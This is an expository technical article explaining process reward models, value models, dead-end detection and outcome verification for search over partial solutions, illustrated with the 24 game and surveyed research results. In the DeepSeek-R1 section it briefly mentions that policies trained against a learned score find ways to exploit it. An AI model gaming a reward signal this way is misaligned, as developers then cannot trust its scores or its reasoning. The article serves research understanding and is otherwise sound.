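# Learned verifiers for partial solutions: process reward models, value models and dead-end detectors

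## The different questions a verifier can answer about an unfinished solution

A learned verifier is a model trained to score attempts at a problem. Many verifiers score only finished attempts. But a program that searches for a proof, a plan or a long calculation usually has far more unfinished attempts than it can continue. It has to choose which ones to work on next, and often uses a learned model to do so.

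A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a partial solution. A value model predicts whether the solver will go on to succeed. A learned dead-end detector identifies attempts that no solver could turn into a correct solution. Two alternatives don't need a learned score for partial work. One is exact dead-end detection, which comes from classical planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from a precise description of the actions and the goal. The other is to let every attempt finish and then check the answer.

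Most of the learned models output a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 may mean that the steps so far are probably right, that this particular solver will probably finish, or that some solution is probably still reachable. An attempt can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a program that misinterprets the score will make bad choices even if the model is accurate.

### Search as a tree of states

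Starting in the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. Each node of the tree is a state, which consists of the problem and everything done so far. The root is the problem alone, and each branch adds one step. A terminal state is a finished attempt, whose answer someone can check; every other state is non-terminal. The policy is the solver that proposes the next step. A language model used as the policy can produce different next steps from the same state, because it samples its text at random from a probability distribution.

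A language model that writes one solution from start to finish follows a single path down this tree. The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N complete solutions independently, the verifier scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score, without ever comparing unfinished solutions with one another.

At each step, beam search extends several partial solutions, scores the results and keeps only the best few. It permanently discards the rest.

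Best-first search keeps every state it has generated but not yet extended in a list, the open set, and always extends the most promising one. A state with a poor score stays in the list and may be extended later, so the score only orders states, whereas in beam search it prunes (discards) them. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) uses best-first search, with a neural network helping to supply the score, on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back.

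Scoring partial attempts can greatly reduce the work needed to find a solution, as an example in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) shows. A solution takes n steps, and at each one the policy moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls into a trap with no way out. A single run succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and k independent runs succeed with probability at most k/2ⁿ. A program that detects the trap and goes back to the last good state needs only 2n steps on average. For n = 20, that is an average of 40 steps, while a single run without backtracking has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. To backtrack this way, the program must be able to tell a trap from a good state. The paper's optimal algorithm does so by looking up how far each state is from the goal, and a learned verifier is a substitute for that lookup.

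### Four questions about a state

Write s for a state and π for a policy. Four different quantities then go by names like "quality" or "promise":

- Step correctness: C(s) = 1 if every step in s is valid, and 0 if any of them contains an error.
- Value: V(s, π) is the probability that π, continuing from s, reaches a correct answer.
- Feasibility: F(s) = 1 if at least one completion of s is correct, whether or not π would ever find it. If there is none, F(s) = 0 and s is a dead end.
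- Answer correctness: R(z) = 1 if the terminal state z has the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

Answer correctness applies only to terminal states, where value and feasibility both equal it because no steps remain. Value and feasibility can differ only at non-terminal states.

Step correctness needs a convention because it is unclear what it would mean for a step built on an earlier error to be correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, therefore describe a solution by the position of its first wrong step. C(s) likewise drops to 0 at the first error and stays there. Feasibility matches the usual notion in planning. *The FF Planning System* (2011) defines a dead end as a state from which no sequence of actions achieves the goal, and also requires that the state be reachable from the start.

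### A worked example: 4, 9, 10, 13

In the 24 game, the player must make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with each number used once. Every step replaces two numbers with their result, so the game takes three steps. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on it in 2023, and Azarmehr and colleagues still used it as a benchmark in 2026. According to *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), the tree for one puzzle has 3,698 states on average. A computer can therefore check whether a partial solution can still reach 24 by trying every continuation, which few problems of practical interest allow.

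Take 4, 9, 10, 13 and three possible first steps.

| | 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9, 13 | 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps correct? | yes | yes | yes |
| Feasible? | yes: (10 − 4) × 4 | yes: (13 − 9) × 6 | no |
| Value | depends on the policy | depends on the policy | 0 for every policy |
| Answer correct? | no answer yet | no answer yet | no answer yet |

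A solution proves each "yes" on feasibility. Proving the "no" for 10, 13, 13 requires checking every possible next operation. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 1 or 169, with the 10 left over. Getting from 10 to 24 in one operation would take 14, −14, 34, 2.4, 240 or 5/12, and none of those is among the results. Combining the 10 with a 13 gives 23, 3, −3, 130, 10/13 or 13/10, with a 13 left over. Getting from 13 to 24 would take 11, −11, 37, 24/13, 312 or 13/24, and again none of those is among the results, so 10, 13, 13 is a dead end.

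Nothing is wrong with the sum 4 + 9 = 13, though. A verifier that checks arithmetic ought to pass it.

### What implies what

Feasibility is the maximum of R over all completions of a state, and value is the average of R over the same completions, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each one. An average of zeros and ones cannot exceed their maximum, so V(s, π) ≤ F(s) for every policy π. A state with positive value is therefore feasible, and a dead end has value 0 under every policy.

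Conversely, a feasible partial solution can have any value, however low. Someone who plays the 24 game at random will usually fail from 4, 4, 10, although a solution is two moves away. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a backtracking method that tolerates errors in learned scores, but it also separates feasibility from value. Its value function is the expected result under a base model, and a footnote distinguishes this from the maximum over all completions.

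In one of their toy examples, a state can be feasible even though its value is close to 0. A model writes a string of fixed length, choosing a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and the string is correct if it contains no c. With h positions left to fill and no c so far, the value is (2/3)ʰ, which is about 3 in 10,000 for 20 positions and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 100. The state is still feasible, because the model can write a at every remaining position. After a single c, the value is exactly 0. No realistic number of sampled completions could distinguish 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ from 0, so sampling can't reliably separate a feasible state from a dead one. A single success proves that a state is feasible, but any number of failures leaves the question open.

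Correct steps do not guarantee feasibility or a correct final answer either. A player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 and continues with 10 + 13 = 23 and 23 + 13 = 36 makes no arithmetic errors but fails to reach 24. In a textbook exercise, the last line of the derivation is the answer, so a derivation without errors gives the right answer. Correct steps can still lead to failure when the task is to find something and a valid move can lead away from it. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the 24 game in a single pass, around 60% of the samples had already failed after the first step. That figure includes both invalid steps and valid steps into dead ends, so it does not separate step correctness from feasibility.

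A step's correctness does not always match its value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a model completing a partial solution can reach the right answer from an incorrect step and a wrong answer from a correct one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates both cases with a policy that makes a mistake and later corrects it, and one that takes a correct step and then makes a mistake.

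A language model reasoning in free text can always write that its last step was wrong and begin again, so as long as it has room left, some completion succeeds and hardly any state is strictly a dead end. Feasibility becomes a serious question when moves are final, as when a box is pushed into a corner in Sokoban, or when the budget is about to run out. It also matters when the rules require every step of the finished attempt to be valid, because no continuation can then succeed after a bad step that stays in the record.

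Value is also the only one of the four that changes with the policy. The sum 4 + 9 = 13 is correct and 10, 13, 13 is a dead end for everybody, but the value of 4, 4, 10 depends on who is playing. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, turn this into a small piece of bookkeeping. Suppose a model learned from completions by policy A and a program now uses it to guide policy B. The error of its score is then the sum of two parts:

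score − V(s, B) = [score − V(s, A)] + [V(s, A) − V(s, B)]

Better training shrinks the first bracketed term but doesn't change the second, so a score that is right for a strong solver can still be badly wrong for a weak one. In one comparison, a trained model's predictions were higher on average than the actual success rate of a weak policy, measured from 16 completions per partial solution. The predictions were too high on familiar kinds of problem and even more so on unfamiliar ones.

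### Two ways to be wrong about a dead end

One mistake a program can make when deciding which states to abandon is to label a feasible state dead and prune it. This does no harm if another remaining state leads to a solution. In the example, the program can discard 4, 4, 10 as long as it keeps 6, 9, 13. But if every solution runs through the discarded state, no amount of further search will find one. The same mistake is less serious in a program that only orders its states, because the mislabelled state goes to the back of the queue, where the search can still reach it.

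The opposite mistake is to miss a dead end, which wastes effort. The waste is trivial below 10, 13, 13, because only ten two-number states follow before the game ends. In a large problem, searching the tree below a dead end can use up the whole budget. In beam search, each dead end also takes the place of another state in the beam. If dead ends fill the beam, the search has lost the solution, just as if it had pruned the state leading to it.

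*What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) reports dead-end rates in Sokoban for several search methods that used the same learned value function. The rate was 18.5% for best-first search and 8.86% for the best method that plans through intermediate goals. The value function was trained only on demonstrations that reached the goal, so its training data contained no dead ends.

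Both mistakes appear in Yao and colleagues' experiment on 5 × 5 crosswords. GPT-4 filled in one word at a time and judged whether each remaining clue could still be filled. If it judged any clue "impossible", the program pruned that state and backed up. Some of these verdicts were false. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typing error, and it sometimes rejected a word on a board that was already solved. Without pruning, however, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, and the number of solved puzzles the program submitted fell from four out of 20 to one. The search without pruning found the full solution to four puzzles, though it failed to submit most of them. The pruning version could not solve three of those four within its limit of 100 steps. The false verdicts therefore lost some solutions, but pruning still helped overall in this small sample.

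### Safe detectors, perfect detectors and certificates

Planning researchers have precise terms for these mistakes. Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp, in *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning*, consider functions that assign each state either ∞, meaning "dead end", or 0, meaning "don't know". Such a detector is safe if it outputs ∞ only for dead ends, and perfect if it also outputs ∞ for every dead end.

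For the 24 game, consider a detector that waits until two numbers remain, tries every operation on them and outputs "dead end" if none gives 24. This detector is safe but not perfect, because it misses dead ends where three numbers remain, such as 10, 13, 13. A detector that never outputs "dead end" is also safe, but it is useless. GPT-4's "impossible" label in the crosswords was not safe. A perfect detector is usually out of reach, because deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete in general (roughly, no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case). However, Ståhlberg and colleagues note that dead ends have a fairly simple description in many standard planning domains.

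Some programs use an unsafe detector and guard against its mistakes. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes a planner whose main scoring function occasionally gives an infinite score to a state from which the goal is still reachable. The paper reports that this is rare, so the planner treats such states as dead ends anyway. It runs a sound check only when it has nothing else left to explore. If the check confirms that all the remaining states are dead, the planner reports that the problem has no solution. Otherwise, it starts again with a different, safe scoring function.

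A certificate is an object that lets an independent checker confirm a claim without trusting the program that made it. The obvious certificate of feasibility is a solution, such as (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, which anyone can verify. For dead ends, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) define an inductive certificate in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*. This is a set of states that contains the state in question, contains no goal state, and is closed, meaning that every possible move from a state in the set leads to a state in the set. A solver that starts in the set can never leave it, so it can never reach a goal. They prove that such a certificate exists exactly when the state is a dead end.

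For 10, 13, 13, the set can be everything reachable from that state: the state itself, the ten two-number states listed earlier, and at most 60 final numbers. A checker confirms that 24 is not among the final numbers and that no move leads outside the set. Listing every reachable state always works in principle, but in a large problem the list may be far too long to write down, and most of Eriksson and colleagues' paper concerns compact ways of describing such sets. A solution is usually much shorter than the full list. A learned score such as 0.02 is not a certificate, because it contains no evidence that a checker could verify.

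### One name for two models

Researchers use "process reward model" (PRM) for two different kinds of model. Gadetsky and colleagues use it for a model of step correctness, and note in a footnote that others use it for models that behave like value functions. Qiao and colleagues use it in that second sense, for a model that estimates the probability that a given policy will complete a partial solution correctly. Zhang and colleagues insist on the difference, with PRMs judging the current step and value models predicting future success. Surveys tend to blur this distinction. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write that the score may predict "correctness, plausibility, or progress", and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, group PRMs and value functions together as ways of scoring non-terminal states. At least one model in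 the survey by Zheng and colleagues, BiRM, estimates both the correctness of the past steps and the chance of future success.

A verifier's training labels are a better guide to what its score estimates than its name is. If people or a judging model marked each step as right or wrong, the score estimates step correctness. If the labels came from sampling completions and counting the successes, the score estimates value. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a "PRM" on such labels essentially means building a value model. From here on, "process reward model" means a model of step correctness and "value model" means a model of a policy's chance of success, whatever term a paper's title uses.

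## Checking only the finished answer

An outcome verifier scores only finished answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main automatic checks: comparing an answer with a known one, running a program against tests, and checking a result with a formal system such as a proof checker. No such check exists for creative writing and many open-ended questions, and developers often use a learned model to score the finished work.

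### What a passed check proves

Exact-answer matching usually requires the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule can compare it with the reference answer. A match proves only that the two answers agree, so the reasoning may still be wrong. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a method that fails on almost every other fraction. In the notation above, this solution has R(z) = 1 but C(z) = 0.

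Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so passing them shows only that the program is correct on those inputs. A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong one for 1900, so it will pass a test suite that doesn't include a year like 1900.

A proof checker checks whether every inference in a finished formal proof follows from the rules. The reasoning is the answer here, so a proof with a faulty step can't pass. Passing establishes only the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant. If a proof fails, the statement may still be true and provable in another way.

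A learned outcome model predicts whether an answer is right but can't guarantee it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early one at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 school-level word problems and trained a generator on 7,500 of them. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to predict which ones had reached the right final answer. On new problems, the program returned whichever of 100 solutions the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

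The training data labeled flawed solutions as correct if their final answers were right, so the verifier was not trained to reject them. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues. Generating more than 400 solutions per problem made the results worse, probably because the larger pool held more wrong solutions that the verifier could score highly.

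### The cost of repeated sampling

An outcome verifier can provide evidence about a state such as 10, 13, 13 only after the policy has finished the attempt from there, usually several times. Repeated failures still don't prove that the state is a dead end.

If a program's independent attempts at a problem each succeed with probability p, it needs an average of 1/p attempts to get its first success. This average, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the program always makes one attempt and starts over with probability 1 − p. At a success rate of 1%, the program needs 100 attempts on average, and about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

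This formula applies to a single problem and can mislead when p is an average over many. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model of that name solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, on a single attempt. If every problem had that success rate, 64 attempts at each would almost certainly solve them all, but only 90% were solved. The remaining problems must have had far lower success rates, so their 1/p may be very large.

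The formula also assumes that the program can tell right answers from wrong ones. A learned outcome model might accept every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, then out of 100,000 attempts the model accepts 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in 11 is right.

### What an exact check on prefixes would save

In the earlier example, a solution has 20 steps and each step falls into a trap half the time. A program with an exact test of whether a prefix (the unfinished text of an attempt) can still lead to a correct solution needs to draw about 40 steps. A program that checks only finished attempts needs about 2²⁰ attempts, or about 21 million steps, because one bad step makes it discard all the good steps in the same attempt.

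The saving depends heavily on how often steps go wrong. If each of the 20 steps keeps the attempt feasible with probability 0.9, the program needs about 165 draws when it checks only finished attempts and 22 when it checks prefixes.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. A program has to produce a string that satisfies some constraint and that a given language model could have written. They measure the program's efficiency by the expected number of calls to the model, each of which draws one token (a word or part of a word). Their process verifier tests feasibility: it outputs 1 exactly when some continuation of a prefix satisfies the constraint. In their example, the model writes D random bits and only the string of D zeros is acceptable. On average, checking finished strings takes D × 2ᴰ calls,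 while checking every prefix takes 2D.

They also prove that the task can be intractable without a process verifier, even when finished strings are easy to check. In one construction, the string must contain an even number of ones. The model picks every bit but the last at random, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after a single secret prefix, where it makes the number even. Finding that prefix takes a number of calls that grows like 2ᴰ. A process verifier as they define it would not help here, because every unfinished prefix has some continuation with an even number of ones and the verifier would accept them all. To be useful, it would also have to take into account which continuations the model can write.

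The other construction is a knapsack problem, in which the program must pick some of D weights so that they add up to a given total. Checking a finished selection is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. With an exact process verifier, the program could find a solution in at most 2D calls, so the verifier's task must be NP-hard too. Botta and colleagues count calls to the language model but not the verifier's computation, so the 40 draws in the example reflect the total work only if a fast exact verifier is already available.

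Rohatgi and colleagues find a similar gap when a program samples using exact values. For answers of H steps, checking only whole answers can take at least 2ᴴ attempts, even when no single step is more than twice as likely in the desired distribution as in the model's own. They add that exact values are usually intractable to compute, and that small errors in learned values can build up over a long answer.

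A safe test that misses some dead ends can still save a lot of work. If the test in the 20-step example accepts one dead end in ten, the program gets through all 20 steps without accepting a dead end about 15% of the time, which is far better than one in a million.

Botta and colleagues also trained a verifier for a small language model that completes sequences of brackets. Whenever the verifier predicted an error, the program deleted the last few tokens and tried again. On prefixes where the model had previously gone wrong, the share of correct completions rose from 33% to 92% at the best setting. On 10,000 new prompts, chosen to be unlike the model's training data, errors fell from 240 to about 179. This gain is useful but far smaller than the exponential saving that an exact test gives in theory.

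### Outcome models applied to prefixes

Some search programs score prefixes with a reward model trained on complete answers. The model returns a score for any text, but its training did not define what a prefix's score should mean.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested this on pairs of dialogue answers in which people had marked one as better. They cut both answers to the same length and compared the reward model's scores. The better answer's prefix scored higher in only 57% of pairs after five tokens and 60% after 50, where guessing would give 50%.

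Part of this weakness comes from the task. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stood in for human judges, they preferred the better answer's prefix in fewer than 45% of cases at five tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. The first few words apparently reveal little about which answer will be better. Xie and colleagues want a scorer to rank the prefixes of any two answers in the same order as the full answers, and they prove that a step-by-step search guided by such a scorer finds the answer the scorer rates highest. An accurate value model would often break this rule, because a wrong answer can begin from a more promising position than a right one.

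*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports results more favourable to the practice. On 50 prompts from the same dialogue collection, the correlation between a reward model's score for part of an answer and its score for the whole was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. A high correlation does not show that the model gives the better answer a higher score. The correlation was also weakest at the start, when the most choices remain in a search.

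*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that score each token but are trained only to make the total match the outcome. Search programs then use the running total as a score for the prefix. If the total for a two-step solution should be 2, the model can split it as 2 + 0, 0 + 2 or 5 − 3, and all three fit the outcome label equally well. Gao and colleagues instead trained the score at every prefix to predict the final outcome. With a small language model, this raised the score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, from 25.4 to 39.1 out of 100, but raised accuracy at choosing among finished answers only from 26.3% to 28.1%. Training only the total had left the model much worse at judging prefixes than its results on whole answers suggested.

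Training on every prefix also changes what the score means. A model that minimises squared error against outcomes of 0 and 1 learns the average outcome of the solutions that share a prefix. That average is the probability of success from that prefix, as *AutoPSV* (2024) states in a theorem, so the model is a value model for the policy that generated the solutions. Cobbe and colleagues' default verifier was already a value model of this kind. It made a prediction after every token and eventually outperformed a version that judged only complete solutions.

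### The case for training on outcomes alone

How much computation a search takes is separate from how much data is needed to train a policy. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that for training, outcome data are statistically no worse than step data, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. In their setting every step earns a reward, and step data include each reward while outcome data include only the total. Their method finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, treats those rewards as observed, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

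With N recorded attempts of H steps each, the error in the estimated performance of a policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often the policy takes a step to how often the data contain it. The proof relies on attempts that pass through the same state. If two attempts differ only before that state, the difference between their totals must come from the earlier steps.

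The result assumes that the data come from a fixed policy, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that C is not too large. The last assumption is a problem for language models. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, the data are generated by coin flips, and the policy being evaluated always picks the first option. If a state records only the number of steps taken, C is 2. If it records the whole text so far, attempts that have diverged never share a state again, and C is 2²⁰. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this loss of coverage when they discuss training language models token by token. Bounds for step data contain the same factor, so the guarantee for outcome data is still no worse, but neither guarantee is of much practical use when C is that large.

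Their theorem also assumes that only the total reward matters. If that total records only whether the final answer is right, then crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 earns full reward. Step labels can mark that move as wrong, so they remain useful to anyone who cares about the reasoning as well as the answer, but they require more labeling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict in 12 steps. Step supervision needs a human expert or a PRM to label all 12, while outcome supervision needs only the verdict.

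Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards derived from completions. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected result under a fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, because these changes add up to a policy's overall gain over the fixed one. If the reward is instead the expected result itself, it can favour a worse policy, because an attempt then earns reward repeatedly for staying in promising states.

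This is consistent with the proofs of Botta and colleagues, which concern the number of draws needed to solve one problem. Even if outcome data is enough to train a good policy, an exact prefix check could still save that policy a lot of work on a hard problem.

### DeepSeek's reasons, and later attempts

DeepSeek's models are the best-known practical case for outcome checks. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the required format without using a learned reward model for reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

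*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. And a policy trained against a learned score finds ways to exploit it, so the developers have to keep retraining the PRM. The report says PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but that their benefit during large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation.

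The company also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier tries to decide which branches to extend. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the developers limited the number of extensions per state, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model that guided the search was also hard to train well enough for the policy to keep improving.

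The report gives no measurements for these failed attempts and warns against concluding that the methods cannot work. The first two objections apply to PRMs in the strict sense. A value model avoids them because its labels come from counting successes, and developers can cut the text wherever they like. The third applies to any learned score, including one from a learned outcome model.

Later work has returned to both methods. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into training on outcome rewards. In one comparison, giving each state its own credit instead of assigning credit more coarsely raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.38 to 61.85. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a PRM only to find the first wrong step, and rewards the text before it.

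*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from a weakness of outcome rewards, which leave nothing to reinforce when every sampled answer is wrong. The training method behind DeepSeek-R1 samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. With 16 answers, the group size DeepSeek used, and a 1% chance that each is correct, all of them are wrong 85% of the time. Before training, the two models tested in the paper failed on every answer in the group for 42–46% of problems in the MATH collection. In the harder DAPO-MATH collection the figure was 79–83%, and one pass of ordinary training barely reduced it.

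Their method uses the outcome check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a PRM only when every answer is wrong. Average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. They trained on MATH and an easier collection. On a sample of MATH problems, the PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well. On DAPO-MATH, where groups most often contain only wrong answers and the PRM is therefore needed most, the scores matched correctness much less well, and many correct solutions got low scores.

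## Process reward models that judge whether steps are correct

An outcome check can reject a long solution, but it doesn't show where the solution went wrong. A process reward model (PRM) reads a solution up to the end of some step and estimates the probability that the work so far is correct. To build one, developers need solutions split into steps and labels for those steps, and neither is easy to get.

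### Steps and labels

Most developers split a solution into steps at its line breaks, but language models use line breaks inconsistently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from 12 models for the *ProcessBench* test. Some solutions had a break after every short phrase, and others had several inferences in one paragraph. The researchers deleted all the breaks, had a language model insert new ones at more even intervals, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed.

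Early step labels came from people. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a school-level problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. All steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The resulting PRM was only slightly better than an outcome model at selecting from 96 solutions. The solutions it selected had wrong final answers on 14.1% of problems, compared with 14.8% for the outcome model, and 3.5% of those with right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 4.4%.

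*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with far more labels and harder problems. OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, mostly from the MATH collection. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. They mostly saw solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM had scored highly, because each contained at least one mistake the PRM had missed. Smaller experiments suggested that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

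The final PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, given 1,860 attempts at each. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The PRM and the outcome model had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models of both kinds on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data.

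Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step many times and combines the verdicts into a label. FoVer, described in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, gets its labels from formal verification tools, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean. Many other projects sample completions from each step and count how many succeed, which produces a value model.

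### From step scores to one score

Let f be the raw output of the model after reading the problem and the first t steps. The model converts it into a probability r = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If the label y is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the training loss for that step is

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

When the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Over many similar steps, the average loss is lowest when the score r equals the share of those steps that labellers accepted. The score therefore estimates the probability that a labeller would accept the step, given the instructions they had.

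Some PRMs learn from comparisons instead. Such a model gives each step a score f and predicts that step u is better than step v with probability 1/(1 + e^(f(v) − f(u))). Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores can rank steps but can't be read as probabilities that the steps are correct.

To compare whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. Three common rules take the minimum, the product or the last score, and each can prefer a different solution:

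| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 six times | **0.90** | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.80 | **0.76** | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95, 0.30, 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.28 | **0.99** |

How to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution depends on how the steps were labelled. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step, so each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is right. The last score alone would be unreliable, because the model wasn't trained on steps that follow an error. Uesato and colleagues' labels say whether everything so far is right, so the last score already covers the whole solution. Multiplying those scores would count uncertainty about an early step again at every later step.

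The product also favours short solutions, as B's win over A shows. This may matter little in practice, since Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as negative, they got 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum.

### The first error, and solutions that recover

If a solution finds x = 2 instead of 3, it is unclear whether a later step that correctly computes 2x = 4 from that value counts as correct. Most PRM developers therefore record only the position of the first error, which is the convention used for C(s) above.

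This makes the labels monotone, meaning that C(s′) ≤ C(s) whenever s′ extends the partial solution s. A ten-step solution then has only 11 possible sets of labels, one for each position of the first error and one for no error, instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. It also limits the labelling work because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, someone without an answer key must look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

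Even experts often disagree about where that mistake is. For ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Three annotators checked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more were added until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept from the hardest collection, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%.

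The convention works badly when a solution corrects itself:

1. 17 × 6 = 92.
2. Check: 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, which makes 102, so 92 was wrong.
3. The answer is 102.

The first step is wrong, so all three get the label 0, and the solution ranks no higher than one that stops at 92. A search program that prunes on this score would discard the attempt even after step 2 has fixed the error. That is correct for a formal proof in which every recorded line must be valid, but not for a task where only the answer and the reasoning behind it matter.

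The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, allow a step that corrects an earlier one to be labelled good. Under that rule the labels would be 0, 1, 1. Their minimum and product would still be 0, so the program would benefit only if it also switched to using the last score.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose a different fix in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They represent the reasoning as a graph of the claims currently in force, with arrows from each claim to the claims that follow from it. Step 2 deletes the claim "92" and adds 60, 42 and 102, which leaves a graph without errors. The labels stay monotone as long as the graph only grows, but they can change back to correct when the solver withdraws a claim. A PRM could score a cleaned-up text version of each graph, and a better score after a step would indicate that the step repaired an error. They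 report no experiments on this, and a working version would need a reliable way to tell which claims the solver has withdrawn.

### Measuring how well a model finds errors

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to Olympiad questions. A model must identify the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that does well on only one kind scores low. One 7-billion-parameter language model accepted every correct solution to the school exercises but located the first error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8.

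Checking only the final answer misses errors in the steps. Among the labeled solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on the school problems and 51.8% on the hardest collection. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so the rates for newer models may differ.

In the first results, PRMs trained on labels made by counting successful completions, such as Math-Shepherd, did worse than a simple classifier trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Several also did worse than general language models that were only prompted to criticise each step.

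### Models that write a critique first

An ordinary PRM scores a step in a single pass, without written reasoning, whereas a generative PRM writes out an analysis of the step before judging it. The generative PRM's score is the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the step is correct.

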